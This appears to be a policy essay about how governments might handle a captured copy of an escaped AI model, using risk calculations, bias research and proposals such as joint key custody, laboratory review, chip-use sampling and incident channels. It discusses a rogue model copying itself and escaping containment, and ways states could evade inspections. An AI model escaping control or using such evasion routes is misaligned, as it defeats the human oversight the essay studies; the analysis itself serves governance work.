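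Containment would become easier with time. Once open-weight models caught up with the stored copy, B could monitor it with an equally capable model. B could then use that model for the work instead, and would no longer need the captured one. But the pressure to use the captured model is greatest in the first months, when B understands it least and has nothing as capable to check it with. If B has the captured model develop its own successor, the capability B must contain starts rising again, and the monitoring models may never catch up.

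## How overconfidence and the value of the prize reinforce each other

Ministers in B must estimate the chance that their laboratory will lose control of the runaway model, then decide whether the model is worth that risk. They could get either step wrong, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows that making both mistakes does more damage than the sum of the damage from each alone.

### When capture looks worthwhile

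Suppose capture gains B an amount *V* if containment holds and costs it *L* if containment fails, which happens with probability *p*. Disabling the model scores zero. B's average result from capture is then

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* = *V* − *p*(*V* + *L*)

This is positive only when *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *L*), so B should capture the model only if it estimates that the chance of a containment failure is below that threshold.

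With a prize of 10 and a loss of 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If the true chance of failure is 30%, B gains 10 in seven cases out of ten and loses 90 in the other three, an average loss of 20. Doubling the prize to 20 raises the threshold to 20/110, about 18%. Capture is still a mistake at a 30% risk, with an average loss of 13, but B can now make that mistake by underestimating the risk by a much smaller amount.

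### Six governments with the same choice

Now suppose copies turn up in six countries with equally good laboratories and the same prize and potential loss. Each government estimates the risk independently. The estimates average 30%, which is the true risk, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so about two-thirds fall between 18% and 42%.

A government captures its copy if its estimate is below 10%, which means an error of at least 20 points, or 1.67 standard deviations. The chance of this is 4.8%. The chance that all six governments delete their copies is therefore 0.952^6, or about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that at least one captures its copy. The table repeats the calculation for a larger prize and for estimates that are 10 points too low on average.

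| Case | Threshold | Average estimate | A given state captures | At least one of six captures | At least one containment failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 10, no bias | 10% | 30% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Prize of 20, no bias | 18% | 30% | 16% | 65% | 26% |
| Prize of 10, estimates 10 points too low | 10% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 31% |
| Prize of 20, estimates 10 points too low | 18% | 20% | 44% | 97% | 57% |

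For a single state, doubling the prize adds about 11 points to the chance of capture, and optimism adds about 15. Together they raise it from 5% to 44%, whereas adding the separate effects would give just under 32%. The combined effect is larger because few estimates lie far below the average and many lie close to it. Once optimism has lowered the average to near the threshold, raising the threshold slightly with a larger prize leads many more governments to choose capture.

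### The most optimistic government decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the effect in the first row the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the one that thinks best of the action decides for everybody, so the action happens too often even if nobody is biased. The chance of a mistake rises with the number of parties, reaching about 50% with four in their example. They also cite Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859, saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

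Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but B wants the model for itself. Its situation is closer to the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to be the one who has most overestimated the value of what is for sale. But a containment failure would also harm B's neighbours, while overpaying at an auction mostly hurts the bidder.

When the true risk is 30%, the lowest of the six estimates averages only about 15%. A government that knew it might be the most optimistic could allow for this, as careful bidders do when they bid less than they think an item is worth. If each of the six added 15 percentage points to its estimate, the chance of a capture in the first row would fall from 25% to about 1%. But governments would also pass up more captures that are safe. At a true risk of 5%, each would capture only 20% of the time, down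 from 66%.

People tend not to allow for what a seller's acceptance implies about an item's value. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports results from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers made offers to a seller who knew the item's value. Buyers who made this mistake would bid too much in one version, too little in another and about right in a third. The actual buyers bid an average of 3.78 where the best bid was about 3.00, 0.74 where it was about 1.00, and 2.03 where it was about 2.00. Eagerness to buy evidently doesn't fully explain these results, since buyers bid too low in the second version.

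### Adding fear of a rival

B may also worry that a rival will capture a copy if B doesn't. Let *q* be the chance of this and *R* the harm it would do B, and suppose that B's own capture would cancel the harm. The expected value of deleting is then −*qR* instead of zero, and the threshold rises to (*V* + *qR*)/(*V* + *L*).

With a prize of 10, a loss of 90, a rival harm of 20 and an even chance that the rival captures, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. This has the same effect on the six governments as underestimating the risk by 10 points, which gave a 74% chance of at least one capture.

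The fear can also reinforce itself, because *q* depends on what the other governments decide. Suppose all six fear one another and each knows that the others reason in the same way. Before anyone adjusts, a government faces a 22% chance that at least one of the other five will capture. Each government therefore raises its threshold, which increases *q* for the others and leads them to raise theirs further. If *R* is 10, the adjustments stop at a threshold of about 14%, and the chance of at least one capture rises from 25% to 42%. If *R* is 20, they stop at about 29%, and the chance rises to 98%. The estimates of the risk are still right on average, and a captor still loses 20 on average, whereas it would have lost nothing if all six had deleted.

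These results depend heavily on the assumption that B's copy would cancel the harm from a rival's copy, which may be false. If B's copy cancelled only half the harm, the threshold would rise only half as much. The formula also favors capture by assuming that B's copy cancels the harm even when containment fails.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* distinguishes two situations. In a "trust" situation, both states would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will cheat. In the second, racing is the only stable outcome because each state fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe. Reassurance from A could change B's choice in the trust situation, but in the second, B would want to go ahead even if it believed A.

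### Why wanting the model lowers the estimate

The people in B's government who value the prize are likely to be the same people who are optimistic about capturing it, although the table lists the two separately. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports what one wants to be true. Kahneman and Renshon (2009) note in *Hawkish Biases* that, in experiments, people's predictions have followed their wishes more closely than the real odds. Owners of new small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, but only about a third of such businesses succeed.

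Keeping the model in a guarded laboratory can also encourage what psychologists call the illusion of control. People are more willing to bet on dice they roll themselves, and under stress they prefer options that make them feel in control, even when those options work out worse. B's cabinet would be under stress, and holding the model would feel more like control than deleting one copy while others might still be running.

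To include this link in the calculation, suppose each unit of *V* lowers the average estimate by half a point. With a prize of 10, estimates are 5 points too low, and the chance that at least one of the six governments captures the system is 49%. With a prize of 20, they are 10 points too low and the chance is 97%. The chance rises this much because doubling the prize now both raises the threshold and lowers the estimates.

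Secrecy cuts B off from the people most likely to correct its estimate. The engineers who know the model best work for the company in A, and B can't ask them about containment without revealing what it is considering. Independent scientists in B probably lack security clearance. If B keeps the copy in secret, it and other governments also lose the chance to learn from each other's mistakes.

The officials who remain may belong to the agency that would run the laboratory, just as the officers who vetted scientists for Operation Paperclip belonged to the agency recruiting them. Such officials may favor capture even without deceiving themselves, because they don't bear the whole loss. If the project's director would share the gain of 10 but could personally lose at most 20, say through dismissal and disgrace, the director's threshold is 10/30, or 33%. At a true risk of 30%, capture is therefore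 a good bet for the director even though it is a bad one for B.

Other biases would affect B before and after the decision. Most people prefer a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the average loss is the same. Ministers who already see B as falling behind may regard deletion as the certain loss and capture as a gamble that might avoid it. Once B has the model, giving it up becomes harder. In one experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 to give it up, while others valued the same mug at $3.50. The effect disappears for goods that people hold only to trade, so a government that captured the model as a bargaining chip might give it up more readily than one that meant to use it.

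### How well officials judge uncertainty

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) provides the best evidence on officials' overconfidence. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, attending four advanced military education programmes. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was true, such as the statement that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The survey collected 63,130 of these estimates.

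Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. A minister who puts the risk of a containment failure at 10% would expect capture to break even if the prize were 10 and the loss 90. If that estimate were as unreliable as the officials' answers, the true risk would be about 32%, and capture would lose B 22 on average. The survey didn't ask about AI laboratories, so the 32% figure illustrates how wrong a confident estimate can be but doesn't measure the risk in B.

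When officials said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. More than two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. All nineteen groups in the study were overconfident, and the bias appeared among both soldiers and civilians, and among both Americans and non-Americans. The six governments' errors would therefore probably be in the same direction, as they are in the last two rows of the table.

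Friedman also found that officials' estimates depended on how a question was worded. For 280 questions, half the officials judged a statement and the other half judged its opposite. The two averages should have summed to 100%, but they summed to 110%, because people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. If that excess divides evenly between the two wordings, B's experts would underestimate the chance of failure by 5 points when asked how likely containment is to hold, and overestimate it by 5 points when asked how likely containment is to fail. With a prize of 10, the chance that at least one of six governments captures the system would be 49% with the first wording and 11% with the second.

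Some of the bias is easy to reduce. A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been, and then made better judgements, almost entirely because they were more cautious. Their average error score fell from 0.291 to 0.274, which was still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

These were quick answers to a survey, and officials deciding whether to keep a dangerous system would take more care. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Of two smaller American studies, one found a mixed record and the other found a record that improved with time. If B leaves the estimate to analysts who work slowly and get regular feedback on their accuracy, it may do much better than the survey suggests. But B won't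 have much time for that if it finds a runaway model in a data centre, and its analysts would have no record of past captures to learn from. The survey also included no officials from countries such as China.

### Overconfidence and attack in a war game

A 2006 experiment by Dominic Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, which Kahneman and Renshon summarise, tested whether overconfident people are also more aggressive. Volunteers from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, each led a fictional country for six rounds. In each round they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash. They were paid and expected a bonus for winning. Before the game, they ranked themselves against the other players.

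Most players expected to do better than they did, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident. This link was statistically significant only for men. Because players ranked themselves before the game, the attacks can't have caused the overconfidence, but an aggressive temperament could have caused both. The experiment measured confidence in beating other people, and no similar experiment is known to have tested whether overconfident players are more likely to keep a dangerous system.

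Kahneman and Renshon claim more broadly that nearly all the biases psychologists have recently found favour "hawkish" decisions, meaning more suspicious and aggressive ones. They would expect B's ministers to read A's request as hostile, to trust an offer less because it came from A, and to give too much weight to the argument that B will need the model if A attacks. The model may well be valuable in a war, but that argument leaves out how likely a war is and whether capturing the model makes one more likely.

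Kahneman and Renshon say the claim caused some controversy when they first made it in 2007. At least one of these biases, overconfidence, could also produce dovish mistakes. Officials might delete B's copy because they are sure that they have found all the others, or that A will keep a promise in return. Kahneman and Renshon concede that people can be too optimistic about peace talks, and they offer their biases as hypotheses to test against what leaders actually believed. Most of their evidence comes from experiments unrelated to conflict.

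A cabinet may not correct its members' biases. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on several of these biases, though not on overconfidence. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. These results also count against the view, which *Fortune Favours the Bold* takes from earlier research, that groups and states make individual biases worse. A cabinet's membership may matter more than how its meetings are run. In a separate study of 2,881 discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, Kertzer (2022) argues that advisers' own attitudes to using force shape what the state does.

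### When overconfidence pays

Overconfidence might be useful to a state. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two rivals who each decide whether to claim a resource. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins. Neither can judge the other's strength exactly. Overconfident rivals do best when the resource is worth more than about 0.7 times the harm each suffers in a fight. They never give up a resource they could have won, and they sometimes get one without a fight because a stronger rival was too cautious to claim it. The best amount of overconfidence also grows with uncertainty, so Johnson and Fowler expect a lot of overconfidence around new technologies with large rewards.

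If the loss from a containment failure stands in for the losses from fighting, a prize of 10 and a loss of 90 give a prize-to-loss ratio of 0.11, at which underconfidence would do best. Officials may be overconfident anyway because, as Johnson and Fowler suggest, people may have kept a bias that helped them in an environment where fights did less harm. Or officials may not believe that the loss is 90.

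In this theory, overconfidence helps only because rivals can back down. A confident government in B might get the model because A and others hesitate to challenge it. Once the model is in the laboratory, the director's confidence does not strengthen containment, and may weaken it by making precautions seem unnecessary.

### Sharing estimates, and real differences in skill

The six governments would do much better if they combined their estimates. If their errors are independent and unbiased, the average of six estimates has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and the chance that it falls below 10% is almost zero. But averaging can't remove an error that all six share. If every estimate is 10 points too low and the prize is 20, the average still falls below the threshold 36% of the time, and all six governments would then choose to capture the system.

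They might also all rely on a single report, perhaps from A's company. The chance of any capture in the first row would then fall from 25% to 5%, but if one government captured a copy, all six would, with an 88% chance of at least one containment failure. Bostrom and colleagues add that parties may not know who else faces the same choice, and often still disagree after sharing what they know. Governments hiding their copies from one another would share very little information.

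A state's low estimate of the risk may also be correct. Suppose one of the six states has an excellent laboratory and a true risk of 5%, so that capture gains it 5 on average, while the others still face a risk of 30%. With a prize of 10 and no bias, the skilled state would make about 73% of the captures. With a prize of 20 and estimates 10 percentage points too low, its share would fall to about 31%, because many more of the other states would also capture the system.

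Confidence is a poor guide to which states are skilled. The officials in Friedman's study who expressed more certainty tended to be less accurate, and 94% of professors in a survey that Kahneman and Renshon cite thought they were better teachers than the average at their own university. B could learn more about its laboratory's skill from the laboratory's record with less dangerous systems than from the laboratory's own assessment.

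### When pessimists can intervene

The argument so far assumes that no one can stop a captor. In practice, A might sabotage the laboratory, bomb it or cut off B's supply of chips. This could prevent some bad captures, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse. If any one of several states can spoil a project, the most pessimistic state decides whether it goes ahead, and sound projects fail too often. A state that greatly overestimated the danger could attack a laboratory that was studying its copy safely, or a data centre that held no copy.

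When actions are reversible, Bostrom and colleagues foresee a wasteful tug-of-war. B might seize a copy, lose it to sabotage and then steal another from a third state, with each side sure that the other has misjudged the risk. Pessimists can act only on captures they know about, so the threat of intervention gives B another reason to keep its plans secret and exclude people who might have corrected its estimate.

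A government that kept a copy of the AI against everyone's advice might find the weakness that would let defenders stop the remaining instances. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that acting against majority opinion has sometimes turned out well, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. But they add that unusual successes may be easier to remember than the more common failures.

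### Losses too large to price

The calculation assumes that B can measure the prize and the loss on one scale, which is reasonable for stolen secrets or a damaged power grid. If a containment failure could kill most people or permanently end human control, no finite *L* seems right, and as *L* grows the threshold approaches zero. B should then delete the model if capturing it carries any such risk. But deleting it might also carry a tiny risk of the same catastrophe, if studying it would have helped defenders stop another copy. B would then have to compare two very small probabilities with almost no evidence about either.

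The size of even a finite loss depends on whose losses B counts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats loss of control as a public cost, borne by rivals as well as the state responsible. Suppose a containment failure costs B 90 and everyone else 810. B's threshold is still 10% if it counts only its own loss, but falls to 10/910, or about 1.1%, if it counts all the harm. B would then have to be almost 99% sure that containment would hold to justify capture. In Friedman's survey, even officials who claimed complete certainty were right less than three-quarters of the time.

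## Arrangements that would make capture less attractive

Whether B captures the model depends on how much the model is worth to B, how much B fears a rival's copy, how well B thinks it can contain the model, and what B would suffer if others found out. Other governments can influence all of these, most easily by agreeing on rules before any model escapes.

The earlier threshold formula left out the cost of being caught. Suppose outsiders have a chance *d* of discovering the capture, and discovery would cost B an amount *S*. Capture then looks worthwhile only if B puts the chance of a containment failure below

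(*V* + *qR* − *dS*)/(*V* + *L*)

The table uses the same six governments as before, whose estimates are right on average. Each faces a prize of 10, a loss of 90 and a 50% chance that a rival's copy will cause it a loss of 20. The effect sizes for the arrangements are invented.

| Arrangement | What it changes | Threshold | At least one of six captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 20% | 74% |
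| Shared findings and access | The prize falls from 10 to 6 | 17% | 58% |
| A penalty of 20 | B has a 30% chance of paying it | 14% | 44% |
| Joint custody | The chance of a rival's copy falls from 50% to 10% | 12% | 34% |
| All three | All of the above | 2% | 6% |

Together these arrangements make capture unlikely, though none does so by itself. Outside review of B's laboratory is not in the table because it corrects B's estimate of the risk without changing the threshold.

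### Sharing what a study finds

State B can learn from the escape without its own copy of the system if it trusts another party's findings. State A's company could run the experiments on its own weights while scientists from State B watch and choose some of the tests. State A would then send the results to every government that had reported the system and shut it down.

Sharing findings about the model would remove most of the forensic reasons for keeping a copy, but it would do little for a ministry that wants to use the model to write software. A would have to offer that ministry access to the model itself, and B would put less value on access that A could withdraw, as Washington did in June. Some findings are also dangerous to share. For example, a list of the flaws the model exploits would help attackers, so software makers would need time to fix them before A sent out the list.

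Governments have bargained over dangerous samples before. For decades, countries sent flu viruses free to a network of WHO laboratories, which passed them to vaccine makers. In early 2007 Indonesia, which by then had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending its samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that foreign companies were using viruses from poor countries to make vaccines those countries could not afford.

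In May 2011 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, agreeing to share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that receive the viruses promise something in return, such as giving WHO a tenth of the vaccine they make during a pandemic. Companies that use the virus-sharing network also contribute a total of $28 million a year.

Indonesia withheld its flu samples because it expected no share of what others made from them, and B might keep the model for the same reason. A promise of benefits can therefore weaken the motive. But the flu framework works by sending samples to more laboratories, whereas an AI agreement would have to share the findings while keeping the model where it is. The framework also deals mainly with physical samples, and companies can now do some of the work without them, using a virus's genetic sequence, which anyone can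 copy. An AI model is entirely data, so it would be even easier to use without sharing the benefits.

The flu negotiations took four years. If the pace METR measured continued that long, the best models' time horizon would grow about ten-thousandfold. Governments would have to settle the terms before an escape, while nobody knows who will be in B's position.

### One copy under joint custody

A and B could instead jointly keep a single encrypted copy of the model. They would split the key between A, B and a neutral body, so that all three would have to agree before anyone could decrypt and run the model. Cryptographers know how to split a key so that someone holding two of the three parts learns nothing about the key.

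Any one custodian could also end the arrangement by destroying its part of the key, which would leave the file permanently unreadable. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests joint off-switches to make rivalry over AI more stable, and a split key would serve as one for this copy. Keeping the copy would require every custodian's continued consent, unlike the smallpox stocks, which were kept as long as the Assembly put off a decision. But a single government that overestimated the danger could end useful research too early.

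The split key protects the file only in storage. To run the model, the custodians have to decrypt it into the chips' memory, and whoever controls those machines could copy it. Observers from all three parties would therefore have to be in the building, with hardware they all trusted. More people there would give a spy more staff to bribe, but would also give each government more chances to notice a theft.

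A would probably agree to share custody of B's copy but not of the company's own file, because the company sells access to the model. Joint custody would then do more to reassure B about a third state than about A. Joint custody also depends on B having handed over every copy it had.

### Reviewing the laboratory before anything runs

Outside reviewers could examine B's containment before anyone starts the model. They might come from countries that neither built the model nor hold a copy. Their most useful test would be to load an openly published model of known ability, tell it to escape, and see whether it succeeds. If that model escapes, a more capable one probably would too.

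A passed test provides less information about a laboratory than a failed one. A laboratory with a 10% chance of failing each test would still pass 28 in a row about 5% of the time, so B would need 29 straight passes to be 95% confident that the chance is below 10%. B would need about 270 to show that it is below 1.1%, the threshold in the earlier example that counted harm to everyone. Each test would have to resemble the whole period of custody, with a model as capable as the captured one. No laboratory could run that many such tests, so reviewers can expose a bad laboratory much more easily than they can certify a good one.

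Exposing bad laboratories would still help. With a threshold of 20% and estimates that are 10 points too low, each of the six governments has a 50% chance of capturing the system. If reviewers removed the bias, that chance would fall to 20%.

B would have reasons to refuse the review. Reviewers who learn how the laboratory works could tell a saboteur, and reviewers from A might fail every laboratory because A wants the model deleted. Other governments might worry that a passing grade would make capture respectable. A government that has waited months for a verdict may also ignore a bad one, so the reviewers need a way to enforce their decision. B could give them a veto by letting them hold the third part of the key.

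### Why nobody can prove a deletion

Inspectors can prove that a particular disk no longer holds a state's AI model. They fill the disk with random data and then ask for pieces of it back. A disk of known size cannot hold both the random data and the model, so correct answers show that the model is gone from that disk. The check does not cover other disks, so other states still have to take that state's word that no other copy exists.

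But the test covers only the disks that B brings out. The inspectors can't tell whether someone has hidden a copy on a drive in a desk, and B can't prove that no one has. Physicists have found ways to prove that information stored in quantum states has been deleted, but these work only if the information was in that form from the start, and model weights are ordinary files.

A simple calculation shows how little an inspection can reassure A. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B has hidden a copy, and that inspectors would find a hidden copy one time in ten. If they find nothing, the chance that B is hiding one becomes

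(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%

B has let foreigners into its data centres and lowered A's suspicion by only two points.

Even if the disks holding a hidden copy would not expose B, the people who know about it might. A could offer money and asylum to anyone who reports a copy, as Pasechnik reported the Soviet germ weapons. If ten people know about the copy and each has a 2% chance of talking in any year, the chance that at least one talks within five years is 64%. With only three people, it is 26%. The threat of informers would push B to keep the group small, which would also limit what B could do with the model.

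### Checking how B uses its chips

Outsiders have a better chance of detecting a captured model once it is running, because running thousands of instances takes many advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes that governments keep reliable track of where such chips are. It also suggests AI inspectors that would read the code and commands in a data centre and report only whether the operator was following the rules, so that no human inspector would see the centre's secrets. The paper calls this idea speculative but increasingly plausible. It proposes the inspectors to detect the development of dangerous new models, but similar ones could look for a captured model.

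Sampling would make inspection manageable. B would keep sealed records of everything its registered chips had run, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces to see whether the results matched the records. If B used 1% of its chip time for the captured model, 100 random samples would have a 63% chance of including some of that work, and 300 would have a 95% chance.

If this kind of monitoring would catch large-scale use nine times in ten, finding nothing would lower A's estimate of the probability of such use from 30% to about 4%. That would reassure A far more than a fruitless search for a file, though only about large-scale use and not about whether the file exists.

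| What B might do | Chance that outsiders notice | How B could avoid the check |
|---|---|---|
| Store the file | Very low | It only has to keep quiet |
| Run a few instances | Low | A handful of chips fits in an office |
| Run thousands on registered chips | High, if inspectors may take samples | Retrain the model and declare it as B's own |
| Run thousands on smuggled chips | Moderate, from power use and informers | Spread the chips over many sites |
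| Rent chips in another country | Depends on the provider | Use a false company name |

Retraining is the hardest of these evasions to deal with. B could also distil the captured model into one of its own and then delete the original. Inspectors might detect similarities by comparing the models' weights or answers, but B would have to give foreigners access to its national models, which few governments would accept.

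These checks would only have to last a year or so, because a captured model would lose most of its competitive value in that time at the pace of AI progress METR has measured. Monitoring that kept B from running the model widely for that long would remove much of the incentive to capture it. It would not stop a small team from using a few instances to break into foreign networks, and one instance with a network connection is enough for the model to escape.

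### Threatening to sabotage the laboratory

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states already deter one another from racing for dominance in AI, because a rival that felt threatened could wreck such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, a rival would start by spying, then secretly sabotage the project, for instance by making its chips fail more often. It might then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. They also think this threat would give states leverage to demand inspections, and they doubt that any treaty would hold without some threat of force.

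The threat would deter capture by increasing the penalty for being caught. Suppose B would lose 20 if discovered, and leave aside the rival's copy. A large project is worth 10 to B, but outsiders have a 60% chance of noticing it, so the expected penalty is 12 and the project is never worthwhile. A small secret project is worth only 4, but its chance of discovery is 10%, so the expected penalty is 2. That project is worthwhile if B puts the risk of a containment failure below about 2%. Deterrence would therefore stop B from using the model widely but might not stop a small secret project.

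The threat is also weaker against a captor than against a developer. Hendrycks and his colleagues estimate that building the world's largest AI data centres underground, where missiles could not easily reach them, would be extremely expensive and take three to five times as long as usual. But B's laboratory might need only a few hundred chips, which would fit in an existing bunker.

Sabotage could also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If A's hackers find a way into an isolated laboratory, the captured system might use the same path to get out. A bomb might kill the guards but leave a backup drive for someone else to find. Cutting the power is safer, since it stops the running instances without connecting them to anything. Stealing the model weights, one of the covert actions on the ladder, would create another captor.

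Capture could also lead to war, because the target state might mistake a theft of files for the start of a larger attack. Hendrycks and his colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on what each step means, to build large data centres far from cities, and to separate threatening projects from ordinary commercial ones. A captured model would make that separation harder to maintain, because the state that took it could run it in the same building as ordinary software, such as its tax system.

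A threat works only if complying makes B safer. B can't prove that it deleted the model, so if A threatens to attack any state that holds a copy, A may attack B even after B has deleted everything. A would do better to threaten an attack in response to large-scale use of the model, which it has some chance of detecting, and to promise to leave B alone if inspections find no such use.

### Fallen satellites

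Under the Rescue Agreement of 1968, a state that learns of a fallen space object on its territory must notify the launching state and the UN Secretary-General, and must return the object if the launching state asks. The launching state must supply identifying details on request and pay the costs of recovery and return. If the state that found the object believes it is hazardous, it can tell the launching state, which must act at once to remove the danger, under the finding state's direction and control.

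An AI version could copy much of this arrangement. B would report the model to A, and A would supply the file's fingerprint. Engineers from A's company would help shut the system down under the direction of B's officials. A would pay for the work and compensate the cloud provider, giving the provider less reason to sell the weights or stay silent.

The hazard clause leaves the finder in control, which makes it easier for a proud or suspicious government to accept. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada chose to search with American rather than Soviet help. It later claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union and accepted C$3 million in 1981.

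A state that returns a satellite no longer has it, but B could return a model and keep a copy. The finder may also learn something from a satellite before returning it. In 1962, before the treaty, a piece of the Soviet Sputnik 4 landed in a street in Manitowoc, Wisconsin, and American scientists analysed it before their government gave it back. The duty to return an object also depends on someone claiming it, and A might not want to admit that a secret military model had escaped. The main effect of a similar AI treaty would be to make keeping the model a clear breach rather than just an awkward choice, so B would face worse diplomatic consequences if caught.

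### The channel between Washington and Beijing

No published agreement obliges a state to report another country's escaped model, let alone return or delete it. The closest arrangement is the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) recounts that at a meeting in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, American officials first proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

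The published terms of the US-China incident channel are very short. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the channel one sentence, and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that this sentence does not define an incident. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version beside it. The two commitments are nearly identical, except that Beijing writes "AI" where Washington writes "SI", for super intelligence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the whole Chinese statement on the summit filled one page.

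According to Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, the channel at first amounted to an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing group of technical staff. In a November speech, summarised in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), Bessent said the two sides would exchange practices for testing models before release. But neither government has said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

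The November summit in Shenzhen did not settle this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails but "didn't get into the definition". Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither side had explained how this would work. By early December, neither government had published anything about the channel that mentioned custody or deletion of an escaped model.

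Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that it includes no verification or enforcement. The US government may not want to go much further. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He would see both joint custody and outside review as steps in that direction.

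Even a modest channel could help in B's case if officials used it quickly, because A could say that the escape was an accident, which would weaken B's suspicion of an intelligence operation. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for this purpose before the September summit. The article also cites the China scholar Carla Freeman, who doubts that such lines work. Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. Freeman expects them to stay silent until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days or longer. A rogue system could copy itself many times during that delay.

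Governments can also share only what they know. Many of these proposals are modeled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up under a 1987 agreement to exchange messages about arms control. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) observes that those governments were reporting on their own weapons, whereas private companies run the most advanced AI, and that some of this year's break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a similar channel for AI would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies.

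Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other about incidents involving its own models. In B's case, A would have to give the warning because it lost the model, but B would not have to disclose what it had found. A might hesitate to warn B, as American officials did over the RQ-170, because B would learn from the warning that the strange accounts in its data centre belonged to one of the most capable models in the world.
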